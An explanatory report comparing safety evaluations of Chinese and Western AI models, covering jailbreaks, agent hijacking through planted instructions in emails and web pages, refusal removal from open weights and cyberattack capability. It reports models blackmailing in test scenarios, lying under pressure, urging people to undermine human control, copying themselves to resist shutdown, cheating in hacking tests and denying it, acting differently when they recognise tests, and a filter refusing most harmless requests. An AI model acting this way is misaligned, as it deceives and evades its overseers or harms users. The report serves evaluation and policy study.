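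CAISI has since tested DeepSeek V4 in two studies. The first reported only on V4 Pro's abilities and cost (CAISI, 2026). The second was mainly about Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but its safeguard tests included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than the other open-weight models and answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese ones. So DeepSeek still seems to have weaker safeguards than Z.ai, but the 94% figure describes a 2025 model and shouldn't be applied to V4.

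CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025, has no results on safeguards against misuse. Its main finding on what the model would and would not say was that it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. This finding concerns content security and doesn't show whether Moonshot guards against catastrophic misuse.

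### Where GLM-5.2's safeguards held

Z.ai's results were better than DeepSeek's in 2025, though uneven. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each model and planted them in emails, calendar events and documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

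Z.ai had done badly on a different hijacking test in the AI Safety Index. The company may have improved its model since then, or trained it against attacks that were already public. The second explanation would fit GLM-5.2's results, which were perfect against known attacks but weaker against new ones.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how the testers framed them. It refused most of 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks without an openly hostile purpose that involved developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request doesn't sound malicious. This is partly a hard judgement for any developer, because defenders also write exploits to check whether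 a flaw is serious.

GLM-5.2 did worse on biology, answering sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the test measures how readily a model answers more than how useful its answers are.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with any filters their developers had added. It ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights with no extra filters, as an attacker could. That is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, but the American results reflect both training and filters, while Z.ai's reflect training alone. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service and warns that results there might differ. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public in China must at least keep a list of blocked keywords, so its service may well be stricter than the same model run from downloaded weights.

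When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results but no results of its own for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. It had received an F for risk assessment on its previous model because of the same omission.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two agencies used only a few cyber tests because of how K3 was set up to run at the time.

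One of these was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score depends on how many of 16 milestones it reaches across the tasks. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The other test was UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

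| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 made partial progress on many of the V8 flaws but never turned one into full control. The American models achieved full control about half the time. The agencies did not name those models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). They are probably stronger than the ones in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report from earlier that month, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the top ExploitBench score, 57%. GLM-5.2's score rose only from 21% to 24% between the two reports, so a change in the test conditions is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

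K3 did relatively better in the network attack. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of earlier UK AISI results, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. K3 was therefore about level with Opus 4.6, an American model released five months before it. However, TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

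K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful American models did so in six and seven of theirs. Because K3 had only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

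K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. But the agencies had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, to measure the most those models could do. The study therefore can't show whether K3 is more likely to help an attacker than the American models that the public uses. Moonshot then published K3's weights, and added restrictions on cyber use only later. The licence conditions that TechInformed describes cover branding and large businesses that sell access to the model, not misuse.

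The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain K3's weakness at hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's outputs would see few good examples of hacking. The test results fit this account, but they would look much the same if K3 were worse at long and difficult tasks in general. Moonshot could also have deliberately kept hacking material out of the training data, but the assessment contains no sign of that, so K3's lower ability should not be credited to caution by Moonshot.

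### How many months behind

Testers usually express the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They find an earlier American model with similar results and count the time between the two releases.

CAISI combines results from many tests using a statistical method from school exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

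| Tester | Chinese model | Tests | Similar American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including coding and science | GPT-5 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
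| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 |

From these results, AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed by more than that in the network attack, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks.

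The estimate could be off in either direction. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best from the open models, so they may be slightly stronger than the tests showed. But the American models they matched all predate the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI doesn't assume open models will repeat that jump as quickly. More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. Since the methods differ, this doesn't prove the gap has widened again.

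Chinese developers' own figures make the gap with American models look smaller than CAISI's tests do. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, measured a gap of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private CAISI coding test the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. These differences make outside tests especially useful, though a company that overstates its model's skill is at least not hiding a danger.

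AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which partly makes up for its lower chance of success each time.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. New hacking skills now tend to appear first in closed American models, so defenders with access to those models have some months to fix flaws before anyone can download a similarly skilled model. If a developer that publishes its weights took the lead, defenders would lose those months unless it held back its best model. This would be true even if it tested its models as thoroughly as Anthropic or OpenAI does.

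### Weaknesses in Western safeguards

Government testers have broken through Western safeguards too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests of more than 30 frontier systems, some run in partnership with the leading companies. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

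Some systems were much harder to break than others. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second model's took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Progress was slower outside biology, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

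Tests of hijacking show a similar pattern. CAISI, UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan analysed a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was hijacked at least once, but some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the models that were harder to hijack tended to work on the weaker ones, but not vice versa.

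AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so weak safeguards on Chinese models are unlikely to be simply a result of the models being less capable. AISI believes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. If so, DeepSeek's results in 2025 and Z.ai's on biology suggest that those companies had worked less on safeguards than OpenAI and Anthropic had.

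The inference is weaker for open-weight developers because anyone with the weights can remove trained refusals, so the same effort achieves less. AISI found that attacks succeed against open-weight models about as quickly as against the less well-defended closed ones. A company might reasonably decide that more refusal training isn't worth the effort, but it would then have more reason to test for dangerous skills before publishing a model.

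The government tests also leave out most of the developers relevant to the premise. The American models that CAISI names as comparisons all come from OpenAI or Anthropic, with none from Meta or xAI, and Mistral is also absent. The tests therefore support the claim that some Chinese safeguards are weaker than those of two of the leading three, but they can't show whether Chinese companies are less careful than the Western followers. The five CAISI reports also don't cover any state-run developer.

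The tests also cover a narrow range of subjects. Hacking is the only severe danger for which both agencies have published measurements of these Chinese models' abilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how much the model would answer, so it doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. None of the reports includes a test of whether a Chinese model would deceive its developer or resist human control.

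### The testers' national interest

CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in foreign AI. When CAISI released its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised it as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A CNAS author has since cited CAISI's findings to argue that the United States should "go on offense against China’s AI developers".

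This interest affects which models CAISI tests and which results officials publicise, but there is less evidence that it distorts the measurements. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing developers' results on some standard tests. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Using its own short tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as the same American model that CAISI had matched it to. Britain is an American ally and the two agencies work together, so the UK result is only partly independent confirmation.

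A bigger distortion may come from which developers the agencies name. Reports on Chinese models name the developer, but when AISI describes how quickly it broke Western companies' safeguards, it doesn't name the companies, several of which had given it access for testing. Readers can therefore learn that Moonshot's safeguards failed, but not which Western company's safeguards lasted only ten minutes.

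American politicians have also gone beyond what the tests found. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment and warns that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Such hidden behaviour is possible in both Chinese and American models.

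## Programmes that test Chinese and Western models side by side

CAISI compared Chinese models only with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In China, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which wrote the framework with red and yellow lines, have run wider comparisons that include Google and xAI. In their results, the clearest gap is between the leading three and almost everyone else, including xAI.

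### How Concordia AI scores risk

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tests models from 15 leading developers for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Capability tests check, for example, whether a model can exploit a software flaw or find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Safety tests check whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and stays honest under pressure. Concordia AI uses honesty as a proxy for loss-of-control risk because people can't easily supervise a model that misstates its abilities or intentions.

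The two scores combine into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. As a simplified example, suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the fraction of safety points the model missed. A model that scores 80 out of 100 for capability and 90 for safety gets 80 × 0.10 = 8. A weaker model that scores 50 and 60 gets 50 × 0.40 = 20. The weaker model counts as two and a half times as risky because it is much more likely to use the skills it has.

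That ranking depends on the safeguards staying in place. If both models were open-weight and someone trained away their refusals, their safety scores would drop towards zero and their risk scores would approach 80 and 50, making the more capable model the more dangerous one. A low Risk Index is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

### Results since 2025

Concordia AI's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index of any model had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The trends differed by developer:

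- OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply for loss of control.
- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biology.

Developers seldom release models that are less capable than their old ones, so the falling index at DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax probably means that their newer models refused more. Some Chinese firms were therefore improving their safeguards, while xAI was getting worse in at least one area.

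Many of the models still had poor safeguards. 35% of them refused fewer than half of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than a fifth of a second set. Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. Only four models scored above 80 for honesty.

Open-weight models did about as well on safety as closed ones, except in biology, where they did notably worse and where a lapse could do the most harm.

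Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised the report for the first quarter of 2026 as showing that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This difference makes commercial sense. A developer can train a model to refuse more kinds of request, and customers and regulators will notice. Making a model honest when it has a reason to lie is a harder research problem, and fewer people would see the benefit.

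In July 2026 Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform could explain some of the rise. The rise also followed a jump in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen in American models that spring. Because the indices depend on capability as well as safety, they can rise steeply even if developers are as careful as before.

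### Shanghai AI Lab's two reports

Shanghai AI Lab published its first set of tests in July 2025, along with the framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers eight Chinese models and ten Western ones, including four from Meta and one from Mistral. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion. The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. It also found that newer models were scoring gradually worse on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

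The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It selected 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese and the rest from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Most tests covered ten or eleven of these models. The report did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests.

Two of the new experiments concern AI agents that learn from experience. In the first, the agent has a record of its past actions and the feedback each one received. It then gets a new request in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. If customers rated the agent highly whenever it gave refunds, for example, it may start offering refunds that nobody authorised. The researchers used 40 such cases and had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each response was unsafe.

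In the second experiment, the agent looks for existing code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and finds a project in which the researchers have hidden malicious code. The agent fails if it uses the code anyway. There were 371 of these cases.

The researchers then repeated both experiments with a written safety reminder. In the second one, for instance, they told the agent to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe. The table gives the average share of unsafe outcomes, with the range across models in brackets:

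| Experiment | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | xAI | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, no reminder | 47% (0–78%) | 75% | 74% (65–80%) |
| Learning from feedback, with reminder | 23% (0–38%) | 58% | 65% (53–83%) |
| Malicious code, no reminder | 88% (84–95%) | 94% | 89% (82–94%) |
| Malicious code, with reminder | 9% (3–21%) | 70% | 75% (60–89%) |

Without a reminder, nearly every model behaved unsafely. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave no unsafe responses in the first experiment but ran malicious code as often as the rest. The other three Western models gave unsafe responses 72% of the time on average in that experiment, almost the same rate as the Chinese models.

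With the reminder, the rate at which the leading three's models ran malicious code fell from 88% to 9%, while the Chinese models' rate fell only from 89% to 75%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and one of ByteDance's models barely changed. xAI's Grok 4 did about as badly as the Chinese models. Age does not explain the gap well, since ByteDance's Doubao dates from the same month as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and still ran the malicious code 83% of the time.

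This is some of the best evidence for the premise, because the same researchers gave every model the same task and the second experiment had plenty of cases. A business that deploys an agent can easily add a warning, and the warning would protect the business far more with a model from one of the leading three.

It is less clear that the gap comes from a difference in care. A model that follows instructions well will also follow safety instructions well, so part of the leading three's advantage may come from better general training. Another weakness is that a Google model judged Google's Gemini along with its competitors. The first experiment also had only 40 cases, so one changed verdict moves a model's average by 2.5 points, and the differences among the Chinese models mean little.

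The laboratory's hacking tests show that a careful developer's model can also be the more dangerous one if misused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 0.335 out of 1, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190, and Grok 4 scored only 0.012. These figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three web firewalls in the test, but they list three models in their table, including the top two, as having got past one.

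### Differences within a country

On several other tests, the country a model came from made little difference. Liu and colleagues had each model try to talk another AI model into changing its vote. The four Western models succeeded 79% of the time on average and the six Chinese ones 83%. Success rates varied much more within each group, from 65% to 93% among the Western models and from 68% to 94% among the Chinese ones.

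Chinese models also differed greatly in how easily hidden instructions on web pages could hijack them. The laboratory tried 30 such attacks on agents built on four Chinese models. One attack worked against MiniMax's model, seven against DeepSeek's and 16 against the smaller of two Qwen models. The test included no Western models, but the results show that not all Chinese models are easy to hijack.

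In one experiment, the Western models did worse. The laboratory told each model to keep an online service running while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down, and counted how often the model made more than three copies of itself. The laboratory's figures for 21 models and settings, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, average 44% for the Western ones and 19% for the Chinese ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made more than three copies in 90% of runs. DeepSeek's V3 did so in 80% and its R1 in none, a gap almost as large as any between two models in the test. A company's safety record can therefore depend heavily on which of its models is tested, which is a problem for every comparison that uses one model per company.

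The experiment doesn't show that Western developers were less careful than Chinese ones. The instructions asked for uninterrupted service, so models that made copies were partly obeying them, and many of the Chinese models were too small to make copies well. Still, someone who counted only this experiment would conclude that the Western developers were less careful.

American models also differ in how often they cheat. In its hacking tests, UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it tries to reach its goal by doing something forbidden or outside the task's limits. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit it.

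### The same model through an API and from its weights

Testers can query a model through the developer's API, the online connection that lets software use it, or run the published weights themselves. Closed models are available only through the API, but testers can use either method for an open model, and their choice can completely change the result.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the behaviour of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two set-ups. UK AISI and CAISI had already measured how well the model could hack. The first set-up used Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active and the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on. The second used the official weights on another company's computers, with no filter and no reasoning. Agarwal gave three other models the same tests for comparison. In one test, the model could blackmail someone in a fictional story, and in another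 it had a reason to lie.

| Model | Blackmail | Honesty under pressure (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 4% | 0.94 |
| Kimi K3, published weights | 22–26% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.54 |

K3 looks more honest than Claude when tested through Moonshot's service, but when run from its weights it looks slightly less honest than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The difference was even larger when Agarwal asked K3 to persuade people to undermine human control of AI. K3 tried in 7% of cases through the service and in 95% when run from its weights.

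The two set-ups differ in both the filter and the reasoning, so the audit can't show whether the filter or the reasoning made K3 behave better. However, the filter was clearly responsible for many of the refusals. In one test, Moonshot's service refused 98% of unsafe requests, but also 70% of harmless ones. When run from its weights, K3 struck a better balance, refusing 86.5% of the unsafe requests and only 4% of the harmless ones. Moonshot's filter also returned empty answers to 93% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions, while Anthropic's filter blocked 59% of the same set.

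Moonshot had therefore built a strict filter for its own customers that covered biology as well as politics, but it then published weights that anyone could run without that filter. It appears to have understood the danger and chosen to guard against it only in its own service. K3's trained refusals were not unusually weak, though. On a standard jailbreak test scored from 0 to 1, where lower is safer, K3 scored 0.05, about the same as GPT-4o and better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.20.

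One person carried out the audit, and Moonshot had not yet replied when it was published. It used single questions, not long tasks with tools. But over 100 runs of each model, the difference between K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on blackmail is too large to be chance. The cause of DeepSeek's higher rate is therefore not something all Chinese developers share.

Publishing the weights also creates a risk that well-meaning users will damage a model by accident. Liu and colleagues retrained three Chinese open-weight models and Google's Gemma on ordinary instructions mixed with wrong medical advice. When only 1% of the material was wrong, one Qwen model's rate of dishonesty under pressure rose by about 30 percentage points, and one ByteDance model's by about 24. All four models became less honest, even on subjects unrelated to medicine. Gemma had the same weakness as the Chinese models, so the problem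 seems to lie more with current training methods than with any country's developers.

Open weights are also easier for outsiders to test, because nobody can cut off a tester who has downloaded them. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key for prohibited biological use after the auditor had run the biology questions. The company's monitoring worked as intended, but it couldn't distinguish a safety test from an attempt at misuse.

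### Models that recognise a test

Agarwal read 100 of K3's transcripts by hand, and in every one the model wrote that it was being tested. It gave the exact name of the experiment in 42 of them, and in 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers designed the experiment. K3's training data probably included descriptions of the test.

Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said that it was in a test in 61% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1% and GPT-4o in none. If models behave better when they know someone is watching, these results make K3 and Claude look better than they should, and DeepSeek look worse by comparison. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, which makes the size of this bias hard to estimate.

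Recognising a test did not always make K3 behave well. When run from its weights, it spotted the blackmail test 91% of the time and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of runs. In a scenario where it could have let someone die, it spotted the test in 98% of runs and never did harm. When it could have leaked secrets, it spotted the test in only 36% of runs and again never did harm. Agarwal concludes that awareness of a test is neither a warning sign nor a guarantee of good behaviour.

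Shanghai AI Lab studied the same problem with a different method in 2025. It told models either that they were being evaluated or that they were in ordinary use, then compared how often jailbreaks worked. Most models behaved similarly in both cases, but some advanced reasoning models were moderately more compliant when told they were in ordinary use.

Concordia AI's platform is exposed to this problem because it relies heavily on published tests, which developers can train on and models may recognise. A developer could therefore improve its Risk Index without making its model any safer in real use. The malicious-code experiment is probably harder to game because the danger is hidden inside an ordinary programming task.

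### CAICT's tests of Chinese models

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests only Chinese models, so its results can't show whether those models are safer than Western ones. They do show that Chinese officials know about weaknesses in Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests from July 2025 of 15 coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable", its best grade, three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

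In another test, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers attacked it. CAICT and Ant Group also examined DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round, with tests in June and July followed by certificates and published results. The certificates give companies a commercial reason to take part, but a company that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT also runs its benchmark with the help of the AI Industry Alliance, whose members make the models being tested.

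### The evaluators' independence

In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to CAISI and UK AISI, did not appear to have a structure for testing frontier models independently. So much of the published work is left to Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, none of which is fully independent of the others. Concordia AI wrote the risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab and helped with its tests. Shanghai AI Lab depends on the state, and CAICT is part of it.

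These ties would be more worrying if the results favoured China. Concordia AI reported that GPT and Claude were the safest families, and a Chinese state-backed laboratory published the figures showing that Chinese models kept running malicious code after a warning. Neither had an obvious national interest in those findings. CAISI's results are in line with its government's policy, so the claim that the leading three have stronger safeguards is much more credible when Chinese testers agree.

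That agreement does not extend to the Western followers. xAI did badly in both Concordia AI's and Shanghai AI Lab's tests, so it is hard to argue that a handover to xAI would be safer than one to Alibaba or Z.ai. The only Meta and Mistral models in Shanghai AI Lab's two reports date from 2024 and early 2025. The lab included none of its own models in either report, so its results can't be used to compare a state-backed developer with private ones.

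## Release decisions, safety teams and incidents

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to organisations it trusted, because the model was unusually good at hacking. The same year, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot let anyone download DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The contrast supports the premise, but less strongly than it first appears, and several Chinese releases since then do not fit the premise.

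| Model | What the developer did | Safety reason it gave | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Gave access only to trusted organisations | Defenders could fix flaws first | Publicity; harder for rivals to copy |
| DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Published the weights | None for publishing | Publicity, investment, a shortage of chips |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights by two weeks | Time to test and strengthen safeguards | Publicity; pressure from Beijing |
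| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cut hacking material from training before an open release | Avoid advancing what attackers can do | Pressure from Beijing and Washington |
| Alibaba's top Qwen 3.6 model | Kept the weights | None | Sales of cloud services |
| Alibaba's top Qwen 3.8 model | Returned to publishing | None | Xi's call for openness; a share of others' revenue |

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

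Anthropic had used Mythos to find long-standing flaws in widely used software, including the operating system OpenBSD. Webster explains that the company wanted trusted organisations to use the model to strengthen their defences. It then built a weaker version for the public.

According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the guardrails on Fable, the public model, and reached the hacking skills of Mythos, the model underneath. Their findings led to the June export order. The US government also told OpenAI at first to give GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, so some of the American caution that summer came from the government rather than the companies.

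Anthropic also had commercial reasons for restricting Mythos. A restricted release advertises a model's power and makes it harder for rivals to train on its answers. But the company gave up sales to most of its customers, so safety was probably the main reason.

### Why Chinese start-ups publish their weights

Webster attributes the Chinese releases mostly to commercial motives. An open release brings a start-up attention while it looks for investors and staff. Chinese firms are also short of chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies do some of the serving.

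The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* recounts a May 2026 conversation in which technical staff at Moonshot described a split inside the company. The research team favoured openness because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. In this account, neither team's argument concerned misuse, nor did the conditions in Kimi K3's licence.

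There is also a safety argument for publishing models. Moonshot points out that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A small hospital was unlikely to be on Anthropic's list of trusted organisations, but it could use an open model, at least through a company that runs one. But attackers get the model on the same day. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that after GLM-5.2 came out in June, security researchers worried that it made automated hacking much cheaper. At the time, officials in Washington were still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

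Comparing Mythos with these models makes the Chinese developers look more reckless than they were, because Mythos was much better at hacking. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at attacking a simulated network and far worse than the best American models at writing exploits. Anthropic had sold Opus 4.6 to the public, so neither company restricted who could use its model at that level of skill. But Anthropic kept the weights private, so it could still withdraw the model if it proved more dangerous than expected.

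Moonshot gave up that option quickly. It set the date for publishing K3's weights before the two governments had released their results. Its staff may have done thorough tests of their own by then. If they had, publishing those results would have been an easy way to show that the release was safe.

### Two weeks of testing for GLM-5.3

Z.ai took a different approach with its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the staged release, only vetted security partners could use the most sensitive exploit features. According to eWeek, Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious requests while still helping with defensive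 tests. The company also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

Two months earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 without any safety results of its own. This time it looked for a danger, told the public about it and changed its release plans in response. The company's failing grade for risk assessment suggested it did none of these things.

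It is less clear how much the two weeks helped. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Once Z.ai published the weights, anyone could train away the refusals it had just added. Volunteers also had very little time to repair flaws in hundreds of projects. UK AISI's estimate of the gap between closed and open models implies that defenders usually get four to seven months.

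How serious this is depends on how good GLM-5.3 was at hacking. Z.ai reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). If that result reflects the model's general hacking ability, Z.ai planned to wait only two weeks before giving everyone a capability that Anthropic had reserved for trusted users. But Epoch AI's cyber index placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. If the index is more accurate, the release was much less dangerous, and the warning served partly as an advertisement.

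The Chinese government may also have influenced the decision. CNAS (2026) notes that Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's meeting on limits for the most advanced models, where the options went as far as barring public release. Delaying the release voluntarily would be a sensible way for Z.ai to avoid being forced to. If that was its motive, the company might be less cautious once the pressure eased, although Western companies are also commonly careful because of pressure from regulators.

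Z.ai was more relaxed about a smaller model in the same series, GLM-5.3 Flash. It first offered the model anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha, on platforms such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. It later confirmed what the model was and published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

### Less hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it in October 2026. It removed hacking-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, but kept general coding material. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters report.

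This kind of precaution suits an open model because it remains in place after the model is published. But K3.1 Pro is still strong at programming, so a determined group would have a good starting point for training it in the missing skills.

Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version without the cuts and giving both versions its own test, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results for four models:

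| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
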